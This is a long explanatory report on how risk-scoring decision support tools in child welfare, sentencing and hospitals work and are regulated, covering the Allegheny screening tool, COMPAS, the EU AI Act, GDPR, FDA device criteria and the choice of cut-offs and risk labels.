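# Governing Decision Support Tools That Show Risk Scores to the People Who Act on Them

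## What these tools are and how a risk score reaches the person who acts

A risk-scoring decision support tool is software that estimates how likely a person is to suffer or cause some defined harm, and shows the estimate to someone who then decides what to do. Hospitals, courts, probation services and child welfare agencies use such tools. The estimate is a *risk score*, a number expressing how likely a defined outcome is within a defined period. The *scored person* is the one whose risk the tool rates. The *operator* is the person who sees the score and acts on the case, such as a nurse, a judge, a probation officer or a hotline worker. Behind the operator stand a *deployer*, the organisation that puts the tool to use and answers for its use, and a *provider*, which develops the tool or supplies it under its own name. (The European Union's AI Act uses "operator" differently, as a collective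 word for providers, deployers, importers and other firms in the supply chain.)

Call screeners at the child welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide more than 80 times a day whether to open an investigation. Since 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score for each referral. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) reports that before then, screeners could look up a family's records but did not have time to make sense of them all. They sent investigators to almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. The risk ranking presumably comes from the model itself.

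In Wisconsin, the operator is a judge, who can order a background report on the defendant before sentencing. The report may come with an assessment by COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant). COMPAS draws on the criminal file and an interview, and shows the risks of pretrial, general and violent reoffending as three bars.

A hospital deterioration alert works faster. Software uses vital signs and laboratory results to recalculate the chance that a patient on the ward will soon need intensive care or die, and alerts a nurse or an emergency team when that number passes a set level. The first response may be just a bedside check, which is far less serious than a wrongly opened investigation or a prison term. Clinicians often don't use such help. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites a review of clinical decision support in which they used it in only 34.2% of the events where they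 could have.

### Advice, automated decisions and scores that no operator sees

An organisation can feed a tool's output straight into an automatic process or give it to a person as one piece of information among several. Only the second is decision support, but the difference is less clear in practice. Meyer points out that a person needs information beyond the tool's output to contribute anything to the decision. For example, a bank employee who knows nothing about an applicant except the score can only pass it on.

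The law can treat a decision as automated even when a person formally takes it. Under the United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a token human does not change its status. In a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the scoring itself is an automated decision insofar as the banks give the score a determining role in granting credit. Barot (2024) notes in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the French data protection authority, that a bank employee still formally took each decision. For human oversight to be more than a formality, Barot writes, the person must be able to detect errors, depart from the output or interrupt the system.

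Whether a tool only advises therefore depends partly on the office that uses it. A hotline can gradually move from advice to automation without any change to the software if its screeners get busier or begin to show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a computer's output when other available information should have led to a different decision.

Some scores never reach an operator. In a *silent run*, a deployer scores live cases but hides the results, to see how the tool performs before anyone relies on it. A deployer may also use scores only to plan staffing. Most of the problems of displaying scores do not arise in these cases, because no operator sees a number that could sway a decision. A score may also be shown to one operator and hidden from another. In Allegheny, the screener sees the score, but the investigator who takes over the case never does.

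### A high-risk person and a high-risk system

"High risk" has two meanings in this field. A high-risk person is someone a tool has placed in its top category. A *high-risk system* is software that falls into a legal class under the European Union's AI Act. *Annex III* of the Act lists these systems by intended use, including tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess whether someone will offend or reoffend, and tools that triage emergency patients.

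Whether a tool counts as a high-risk system therefore doesn't depend on whether it rates a suspect "low" or "high". A tool also remains high-risk when a human makes the decision. One of the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* examples is a system that scores detained young suspects for the police, which counts as high-risk even though officials weigh the score alongside other information and decide for themselves. Software that only checks whether a probation officer has filled in every field of a risk form is exempt, regardless of how dangerous the person being assessed may be.

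The word "risk" also has more than one meaning. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A risk score usually covers only the probability of one outcome, so the operator has to judge how severe the harm could be in the case at hand.

### The path of a score

The Allegheny tool is unusually well documented, which makes its score a good one to follow from start to finish.

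The screener first checks the caller's information and looks up everyone in the household in the county's data warehouse, which holds administrative *records* such as earlier referrals. The deployer controls this step, within limits set by the legislature. Pennsylvania law lets the county choose whether to investigate or dismiss general protective service referrals, and the tool supports that choice. These referrals made up 79% of the department's total in 2017.

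The next part is the *model*, the formula that turns records into a number. The provider, a university team led from Auckland, built the first one from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, with 800 data features to draw on. The most important choice is what to predict, and a deployer that leaves it to the provider gives up much of its control over the tool. The first version predicted both a further referral and a child's removal from home. Later versions dropped re-referral because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The model now predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal within two years. The county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the same score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. Removal and harm are not the same, since some harm never comes before a judge and some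 removals may be mistaken.

Even when the outcome is settled, analysts can build different models from the same records. Meyer describes an exercise in which 29 groups used the same data set to test whether footballers with darker skin get more red cards. The groups chose 21 different combinations of variables, and about two-thirds of the groups found a significant effect.

The tool converts the model's output to a number, from 1 to 20 in Allegheny and from 1 to 10 on each COMPAS bar. The provider usually designs the scale, and operators can easily misread it. In Allegheny, 20 is the highest possible score, not a 20% risk. A COMPAS score comes from comparing the defendant with a group of similar people, so it does not predict what that particular defendant will do. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the leading case on such scores at sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court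 recorded a defence expert's complaint that judges do not know whether the comparison group comes from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The deployer may then turn the number into a *risk category*, a label that covers a range of scores. A *cut-off* is a score that separates two categories or triggers an action. In Allegheny, a score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the household makes the referral "high-risk protocol". A score of 1 to 12 makes it "low-risk protocol" if every child is at least seven. The department's leadership sets these rules and has changed them over time, partly in response to frontline staff. The deployer can change which families fall under each protocol by moving a cut-off, without any change to the provider's model.

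The screen shows the protocol label instead of the number, so a screener whose referral scores 19 under the high-risk rule does not see the 19. An earlier display drew the score as a thermometer. The department's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019) reported that 70% of screeners with an opinion said the thermometer helped to a limited degree or not at all. The deployer controls the display in Allegheny, but legislatures and higher courts help decide what sentencing judges see. Several state legislatures require that judges receive risk assessments at sentencing, while other states only permit it. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported that Wisconsin's supreme court ordered warnings to accompany COMPAS scores.

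The operator makes the *decision*, though seldom alone. In Allegheny, a protocol label sets a default, to investigate or to dismiss, and a supervisor can *override* it, which means departing from what the score or category recommends. Overrides were common under an earlier version of the rule. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives a concurrence rate of 61% for referrals that the tool marked for automatic investigation between December 2016 and November 2018.

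In Eric Loomis's case, the judge cited the COMPAS assessment among the reasons for ruling out probation. The report containing the assessment included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison. The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without the score, a claim that is hard to check. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but held that a score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community.

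The next steps are the *outcome* and a *new record*. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services argues that because investigators and caseworkers never see the score, it does not affect their findings or the decision to remove a child. That seems right about the investigator's own judgement, but the score has still helped to choose which families the investigator meets, and a court can hardly order a removal in a case that no one investigated. The court controls the removal order, while the deployer controls the record of it. The referral becomes an input to the family's next score and may become part of the data for the next model. This is a *feedback loop*: the score changes decisions, the decisions change outcomes or records, and people then use those outcomes or records to judge or retrain the tool.

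### Measuring a score: 10,000 referrals

The usual measures of a tool's quality are easiest to understand with invented numbers. Suppose a hotline receives 10,000 referrals, and serious harm later occurs in 300 of them. The tool flags 500 referrals as high risk, including 90 of those 300.

| | Serious harm later | No serious harm later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 410 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 210 | 9,290 | 9,500 |
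| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the outcome that the tool flagged, here 90 of 300, or 30%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases in which the outcome occurs, here 90 of 500, or 18%. The *base rate*, the share of all referrals that end in serious harm, is 3%, so harm is six times as common among flagged referrals as among all referrals. A provider could truthfully advertise that sixfold difference, and a critic could truthfully object that the tool misses 70% of the cases that end in serious harm and that 82% of the referrals it flags do not end in serious harm.

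Accuracy is close to useless as a measure here. The tool classifies 93.8% of referrals correctly, but software that never flagged anyone would classify 97% correctly. The number of flags also limits the positive predictive value, because with 500 flags and only 300 harmful cases, even a tool that flagged every harmful case would reach only 60%.

*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the average predicted risk for the 500 flagged referrals is 18%, the tool is well calibrated for that group as a whole. If the average is 40%, the tool still flags the same families, but its average prediction is more than twice the observed rate.

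In statistics, *discrimination* means how well the scores separate cases with the outcome from cases without it, not unfair treatment. A common measure is the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen referral that ended in serious harm has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation.

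The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk would ruin the calibration without changing the AUC. It also provides little information about performance at any particular cut-off. The example contains 2.91 million pairs (300 × 9,700) of one referral with the outcome and one without, and the table shows which referral scored higher only when one was flagged and the other was not. The table's four counts are therefore consistent with any AUC from about 0.29 to 0.97. A deployer that knows only the AUC cannot work out how many families its cut-off will flag wrongly.

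All these measures compare the tool's output with what later happened. For Meyer, a tool's value depends instead on whether people make better decisions with it than without it. The screeners might have investigated all 90 correctly flagged families without the tool.

Governing such a tool thus means settling who decides what the operator sees, how to monitor the tool's effects, and who can intervene. In Wisconsin, the provider designed the bars, the corrections department chose the tool and wrote cautions into the report, and the supreme court added its own warnings. Monitoring the effects may require a *holdout*, a randomly chosen set of cases for which the deployer withholds the score after launch, to compare with cases in which the operator sees it.

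The power to step in matters most when the tool is wrong. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) found in *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) that one probation algorithm had been running with its formulas swapped. The inspectorate calculated that this led to a wrong assessment of reoffending risk in about a quarter of recommendations. The probation service has paused OxRec, its tool for predicting reoffending. According to the Dutch justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid), the pause was coordinated with the prosecution service, the judiciary and the prison service, which commission the advice, and OxRec will return once all the improvements are in place.

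## Finding out which laws apply to a tool that only advises

Describing a tool as advisory exempts it from rules about automated decisions less often than one might expect, even if the software only supplies a score and a nurse or judge decides. Under the EU AI Act, a human decision-maker has almost no bearing on whether a tool is a high-risk system. Under EU data protection law, whether the rules on automated decisions apply depends on how heavily that person relies on the score. Under US medical device law, whether the software counts as a device depends largely on whether a clinician has the means and the time to check its reasoning. A deployer has to work through these laws separately, because the same tool can be regulated under one and not another.

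### Classifying the tool under the EU AI Act

The most detailed official interpretation of the classification rules is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the consultation would run until 23 July and that the final version was due by the end of 2026, so details may still change.

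A deployer first asks whether the software is an AI system. The Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A model fitted to tens of thousands of past cases, as in Allegheny, very probably qualifies, but a paper form on which an officer adds up points does not.

The next step is to check whether the tool is banned. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has prohibited tools that rely solely on profiling or personality assessment to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The human's role matters here, because the European Commission reads the ban as allowing a tool that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A reoffending score for a convicted person would normally be allowed, but a score for someone nobody has reason to suspect might not be.

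If the tool is lawful, the next step is to check whether its *intended purpose* is listed in Annex III. The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission warns that ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose sales material promotes them. Most of the criminal justice tools discussed here are clearly covered. The Commission's examples include reoffending scores for criminal courts and prisons, and assessments that help probation officers advise on conditional release. Software that predicts where burglaries will happen, without linking the prediction to identifiable people, falls outside the entry that covers these examples.

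Annex III may not cover a European hotline that copied Allegheny's tool, because the list is exhaustive and has no entry for child protection. The closest entries cover access to essential public benefits and services, and assessments by or for law enforcement authorities of who may become a victim of crime. Deciding whether to investigate a family seems unlikely to fit either entry, although the possible harm to the family is at least as serious as in many of the listed uses.

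Hospital software can count as high-risk under the Annex III entry on emergency triage. It also counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess the device. A ward deterioration alert is more likely to be classed as high-risk under product law than under the triage entry.

A tool on the Act's high-risk list stays on it even if a human makes the decision, as the example of the detained young suspects showed. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change the tool's purpose, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

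### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) offers a way out for listed tools that do not materially influence a decision. A tool needs to meet only one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review;
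- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission does not regard an advisory risk score as mere preparation for someone else's decision. It accepts output as preparatory only if the output is general, such as references to the relevant legislation and internal guidelines. In the Commission's view, a recommendation or evaluation specific to the case plays a "decisive role". Scoring or ranking the input is not a narrow procedural task either, because it is likely to have a broader effect on the assessment.

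The word "decisive" seems too strong for a score that a judge may barely look at, and the Court of Justice could one day interpret the exemption more broadly. That would rarely help the provider of a risk score, because under Article 6(3) a listed tool that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption.

Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. Estimating whether an offender will reoffend or a patient will get worse is profiling because it involves a prediction about that person, whereas merely sorting people by age, sex or height does not necessarily involve any prediction or judgement. Nearly every risk score about an individual is therefore profiling, so the exemption is of little use to the tools in this field.

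A probation service might buy software to collect prior convictions and earlier reports into a case file. The Commission gives almost exactly this example of an exempt tool. If the provider adds a module that uses the file to estimate the risk of reoffending, that module is high-risk. Selling the two as separate products does not keep the filing part exempt if they are set up to work together, because the Commission assesses such combinations as a single system.

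The provider itself assesses whether its tool qualifies for the exemption. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before the tool goes on the market and register the tool in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the tool and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The Commission encourages deployers to look up the entry before they buy, which takes little effort and is worth doing. Buyers should be suspicious if the entry claims the exemption for a tool that shows individual risk scores.

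A deployer can also become a provider, which carries much heavier duties. According to the European Commission, this can happen when the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a hospital buys software that forecasts how many emergency patients will need a bed, to help plan staffing. If the hospital reconfigures the software to rank individual patients for the triage nurse, it has changed the software's purpose and probably takes on a provider's duties.

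### When the EU duties begin

High-risk status brings duties of documentation, human oversight and monitoring, which later sections cover, but these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under product law. Legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. A triage tool that is also a medical device could fall into both categories, so a careful deployer would plan for the earlier date.

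The Act will apply to tools already on the market or in use by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market or into service, so a provider may keep selling copies of an old model without meeting the new requirements. A private clinic could in principle use such a tool indefinitely.

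If a high-risk system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployer must bring it into compliance by 2 August 2030, even if its design has not changed. A public probation service that launches a tool in November 2027 would have more than two and a half years to comply, while one that launches a new tool in January 2028 would have to comply from the first day. This gives agencies a reason to launch early, which is undesirable if a tool still needs testing.

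The regulation's recital on the grace period does not settle what a significant design change is. Retraining the same model on newer records might not be one. Changing what the model predicts, as Allegheny did when it dropped re-referral, would be hard to describe as anything else. (The Commission's May draft still gives 2 August 2026 as the date that separates old systems from new ones. The July regulation has replaced it.)

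### When the score counts as the decision

EU data protection law already applies. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation generally may not leave a decision about someone entirely to automated processing, such as profiling, if the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21) largely determines which decisions count as based "solely" on automated processing.

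The case began when a bank refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decision. The Court held that the scoring itself counts as the decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every loan application when the score was low.

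The Court's main reason was to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use Article 22 against SCHUFA, which knew how the score was produced, and the bank would generally be unable to explain it. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital or benefits office that buys scores from an outside firm. An agency that calculates the scores it uses doesn't have this problem, so the simpler question there is whether its staff really contribute to the decision.

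The Court gave no percentage for "strongly", and how often operators follow the score cannot settle the question alone. Screeners might agree with a tool in 95% of cases because they defer to it, or because the score and their own judgement reflect the same obvious facts. The 61% concurrence in Allegheny for referrals marked for automatic investigation would be fairly good evidence that people there were exercising some judgement. A deployer with a much higher figure would need other evidence, such as case notes that record information the model did not have, or decisions from a silent run to compare with those made after launch.

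If Article 22 applies, the deployer may take such decisions only where they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A public agency will usually need legal authorisation, since a family under investigation has no contract with it and can hardly consent freely. When police, probation services and criminal courts process data about offenders, they mostly come under the Law Enforcement Directive instead of the GDPR. Its Article 11 contains a similar rule on solely automated decisions. SCHUFA is a ruling on the GDPR, so applying it to a reoffending score requires an argument by analogy, though quite a natural one.

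### The four criteria for medical software in the United States

In the United States, a hospital tool faces a different test, which Congress wrote into the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. Decision support software escapes the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
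2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It is meant to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

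The third criterion used to be the main obstacle for risk scores. In guidance from 2022, the FDA said that a risk score for a specific disease failed it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, omits this statement. Such scores can still fall under device law, because the FDA still holds that software giving one specific output, rather than a set of options, fails criterion 3. However, the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, a policy lawyers call *enforcement discretion*.

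*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an FDA town hall held in March, records a question about how the agency treats software that shows a single risk score. Aneesh Deoras, an FDA official, answered that it falls under enforcement discretion, provided that a single score is clinically appropriate. Such a tool is still legally a device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the device requirements against it. The guidance binds neither the FDA nor the public, so the agency could change its position without new legislation.

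### One cardiovascular score in three versions

An example in the FDA's guidance shows that small changes to a tool can end this leniency. The software in the example predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a heart hormone. The FDA then varies the inputs and the time horizon.

| Version | What goes wrong | How the FDA treats it |
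|---|---|---|
| Established inputs, no urgent decision | Criterion 3: a single specific output | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements |
| The same, plus genetic variants of unproven relevance | Criteria 1 and 2 as well | A device under active oversight |
| Established inputs, event within the next 24 hours | Criterion 4 as well | A device under active oversight |

The genetic version fails two criteria. Criterion 1 rules out patterns as inputs, and the FDA regards gene sequences and files of genetic variants as patterns. Criterion 2 requires the relevance of the information to rest on well-understood and accepted sources, and here it does not. Better evidence would fix only the second failure, because the input would still be a pattern. The FDA counts even software that recommends approved treatments as a device if it reads a file of the patient's variants. However,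 software can stay outside device law if a clinician enters the result of an authorised mutation test and the software lists matching treatments for the same cancer.

In the 24-hour version the inputs are acceptable, but the clinician has too little time to consider the basis of the prediction. The FDA links this to automation bias, which it expects to increase when people must act urgently. But Deoras added that predicting harm within 24 hours does not by itself make software fail criterion 4, and neither does use in intensive care. The answer depends on how soon the clinician has to decide. A provider could therefore have a reasonable case that a next-day prediction meets the criterion if staff discuss it at a scheduled meeting, but a poor one if the same prediction arrives as an alarm.

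The FDA does not exempt hospital deterioration alerts from regulation as medical devices. It says that software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate measurements to warn of deterioration fails all four criteria for exemption, and that a sepsis alarm fails criteria 3 and 4. Software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings also fails criteria 3 and 4, which is harder to reconcile with the FDA's emphasis on urgency.

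### What independent review requires

To meet criterion 4, users need information as well as time. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The output should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data. The FDA expects adequate background information even if the software is proprietary.

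One of its examples, a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, fails on these grounds alone and is therefore a device. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, the decision is not urgent, and the labelling explains the tool's purpose and intended patients. But the clinician cannot tell which items from the record the tool considered, which variables mattered most, or whether the training and validation data were independent. They also cannot see how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity, so they cannot judge whether the data set, though large, resembles their own patients.

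Criterion 4 has a weakness of its own, because it concerns what the software is meant to make possible. A tool that offers a clear explanation can meet the criterion even if nurses never open it. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion, but Deoras said the agency has no specific recommendations for such tests. A deployer therefore cannot take "non-device" status as evidence that its staff review anything. It can at least ask the provider whether the tool has FDA authorisation, meets all four criteria, or relies on enforcement discretion, and which uses of the tool that answer assumes.

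### Two American laws that do not depend on device status

A US hospital has to consider discrimination law even when its software is not a medical device. Federal regulation 45 CFR 92.210, which the health department issued in 2024, forbids federally funded health programmes from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers automated and non-automated tools that support clinical decisions, including paper flowcharts, even if a clinician makes the final decision. Since 1 May 2025, the rule has also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The ban on discrimination also applies to tools that use none of these inputs. The department can amend the rule, so a hospital should check the current text.

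Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, reached well beyond medicine. It covered AI systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions about matters such as health care and essential government services. A factor was substantial if an AI system generated it, it assisted in the decision, and it could alter the outcome. Almost any score that an operator sees could meet that definition, so a deployer would have little basis for arguing that a tool only advises. In August 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 and left the dispute over its substance to their 2026 session. A deployer in Colorado should therefore begin with the statute as it stood after that session, since the 2024 definitions may no longer apply.

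## Setting the risk categories and their cut-offs

Whichever laws apply, someone has to decide at what score a case becomes "high risk". With a lower cut-off, investigators look into more of the harmful cases, but they also visit more families in which no serious harm would have occurred. Statistics alone can't determine the cut-off, because choosing it means deciding how many errors of each kind to accept.

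### What a lower cut-off buys

In the hypothetical hotline from earlier, serious harm follows 300 of 10,000 referrals, and the tool flags 500. Suppose the deployer lowers the cut-off so that the tool flags 2,000.

| | 500 flagged | 2,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases caught | 90 | 195 |
| Harmful cases missed | 210 | 105 |
| False flags | 410 | 1,805 |
| Sensitivity | 30% | 65% |
| Positive predictive value | 18% | about 10% |

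The extra 1,500 flags catch 105 more harmful cases. Only 7% of the extra flags are correct, so each additional harmful case caught takes about 14 more investigations. That 7% matters more to the decision than the 10% average for the whole group.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad a missed case is compared with an investigation. The next table counts the burden of one investigation, meaning the worker's time and the family's distress, as one unit. The weights are invented, and the table assumes that the hotline investigates only the flagged referrals and that every investigation prevents the harm.

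| One missed case is as bad as | Total cost, 500 flagged | Total cost, 2,000 flagged | Total cost, all 10,000 investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 investigations | 2,600 | 3,050 | 10,000 |
| 20 investigations | 4,700 | 4,100 | 10,000 |
| 100 investigations | 21,500 | 12,500 | 10,000 |

If the hotline flags 500 people, it carries out 500 investigations and misses 210 cases. Counting each missed case as equal to 10 investigations, the total is 2,600. Flagging 2,000 people adds 1,500 investigations and avoids 105 missed cases, so it is the better choice if a missed case is worse than about 14 investigations (1,500 ÷ 105). If a missed case is worse than about 76 investigations, investigating everyone is better. People who agree on all the statistics can therefore want different cut-offs because they disagree about how bad a missed case is.

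If the tool is well calibrated, a case is worth investigating when its predicted probability is higher than the cost of an investigation divided by the cost of a missed case. At a ratio of 1 to 20, the threshold is 5%. If investigations prevent only half the harm, the threshold doubles to 10%, and the extra 1,500 flags, with their 7% rate, are no longer worth investigating. A deployer therefore needs to know how much harm its investigations prevent as well as how accurate its tool is.

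Real tools show the same pattern. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) reports that 31% of referrals in the top 13% of scores led to foster care within two years, compared with 20% of those in the top 42%. Per 100 referrals, flagging the smaller group would identify about four future placements and flagging the larger group about eight, so roughly three times as many flags would identify about twice as many placements.

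### Who should choose the number

Allegheny County's leaders cared most about deaths and near-deaths from abuse, so they set the original cut-off for mandatory investigation to capture as many of the affected children as possible. The rule would have covered 24% of all referrals and 49% (60 of 123) of those linked to such a death or near-death.

That 49% overstates the share of deaths the rule could prevent, because many of the events had happened before the referral or at about the same time. The event came more than 50 days after the referral in only 18 cases. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledged this and treated the events as a marker of high-risk families. That choice is defensible, but a different marker could have produced a different cut-off.

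Providers also make choices that affect who ends up in a category. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes a hypothetical family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The hotline report concerns the five-year-old, who has the lowest score, but the whole household falls under the high-risk protocol because the tool applies the highest score of any child. In the data the ACLU analysed, this rule would have labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households. The ACLU argues that such design decisions amount to policy made without meaningful democratic oversight.

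A provider knows the error rates best, but it has no mandate to decide how many families an agency should investigate. An agency head has that mandate and can change a cut-off quickly, but faces pressure to lower it because a missed death makes headlines and an unnecessary investigation rarely does. Staff shortages create pressure to raise it. A legislature has more legitimacy but is slow, and a cut-off written into a statute could lose its meaning when the provider retrains the model.

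Some American courts involve more people in the choice. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores people awaiting trial, and local teams decide what should follow from the scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, written for courts that use the PSA, recommends that these teams include judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, and jail and victim services staff. The list omits people who have been through the system, although later guidance from the same initiative adds community members.

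It would probably be most workable for the legislature to decide which actions may follow from a score, and for the agency to set the cut-off in public after publishing the expected errors at several possible cut-offs. The provider would supply the table of expected errors.

### The top 5% or everyone above 20%

A *relative* category contains a fixed share of cases, such as the 5% with the highest scores. An *absolute* category contains every case with a predicted probability above a fixed cut-off, such as 20%. The two can contain the same cases at launch but different ones later if the base rate changes.

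Suppose serious harm becomes half as common at every score level in the invented hotline. The top 5% still contains 500 families, but harm now follows in 45 cases instead of 90, so the positive predictive value falls from 18% to 9%. The label and workload stay the same, but there is less reason to investigate. With an absolute cut-off of 20%, a family whose risk fell from 30% to 15% would drop out of the category. If harm became twice as common, the absolute category would grow, perhaps beyond what staff could handle, and a category fixed at the top 5% would leave a larger number of dangerous cases unflagged.

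An absolute category works this way only if the provider recalibrates the model. Otherwise the software keeps producing the old probabilities, and "over 20%" is no longer true of the people above the cut-off.

Allegheny's scale combines percentile ranks with fixed cut-offs. A child scores 20 if their predicted risk would have been in the top 5% among referrals from 2010 to 2014, so the share of today's children who score 20 can drift away from 5%.

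The same relative label can also correspond to different levels of risk in different places. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services compared its model with Structured Decision Making, a checklist-based tool that California's counties use. Each tool's "very high" group contained 7% of cases, but 13% of that group later had a child removed in California, compared with 36% in Allegheny. Part of the gap may reflect a better model in Allegheny, but removals were also more common in its sample overall (9% against 5%), and its follow-up was six months longer.

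### Labels, percentages and frequencies

A risk label also doesn't specify which outcome it refers to. In *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics*, a report to Los Angeles County's supervisors, Nash (2017) writes that within 18 months, 49.4% of California families rated "very high" had a new investigation, 22.9% had a substantiated finding of maltreatment, and 13.4% had a child removed. The tool rates the chance of another referral, so a worker who reads "very high risk" as "this child will probably have to leave home" is badly mistaken. Even in Allegheny, where the model predicts removal, children with the top score are removed less than half the time. The ACLU suspects that many people would guess a higher figure.

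A percentage is harder to misread in this way, but its wording still matters. The *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department, labels a score of 4 for new arrests "68% Likely Arrest Free". The same risk could be worded as "32% likely to be arrested", or as a frequency, "about 32 of every 100 people with this score are arrested". The frequency makes it clearer to a judge that the number describes a group.

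Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Promoting Success* recommends stating the likelihood of success. The same initiative advises courts not to colour any part of the matrix orange or red, because most people succeed on release and those colours can cause needless alarm. This advice is sensible, but a display that stresses success could make a judge too relaxed about a serious risk.

None of these figures measures what a screener or judge takes "high risk" to mean. A deployer can easily find out before launch by showing operators the label and asking how many of 100 cases with that label they expect to end in the predicted outcome. If the answers range from 10 to 90, the label doesn't give operators a shared understanding of how likely the outcome is.

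Hotline workers who see only a number have to choose their own cut-offs, which may differ. Categories make their treatment of similar families more consistent and avoid suggesting that the tool can distinguish a 31% risk from a 32% one. The drawback is that families with nearly the same score can be treated differently if a cut-off falls between them. In Allegheny, scores of 17 and 18 can lead to different protocols, while 18 and 20 look the same on the screen. Categories seem best suited to decisions where a set action follows. A percentage for a clearly defined outcome is more useful when the operator has to weigh the score against other information.

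### Attaching an action to a category

When a risk category triggers an action, its cut-off directly affects what happens to people. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found that investigations rose substantially for children under the high-risk protocol, whose default is to investigate. The evaluation covers both the tool and the policy changes around it, so the label may not explain the whole rise.

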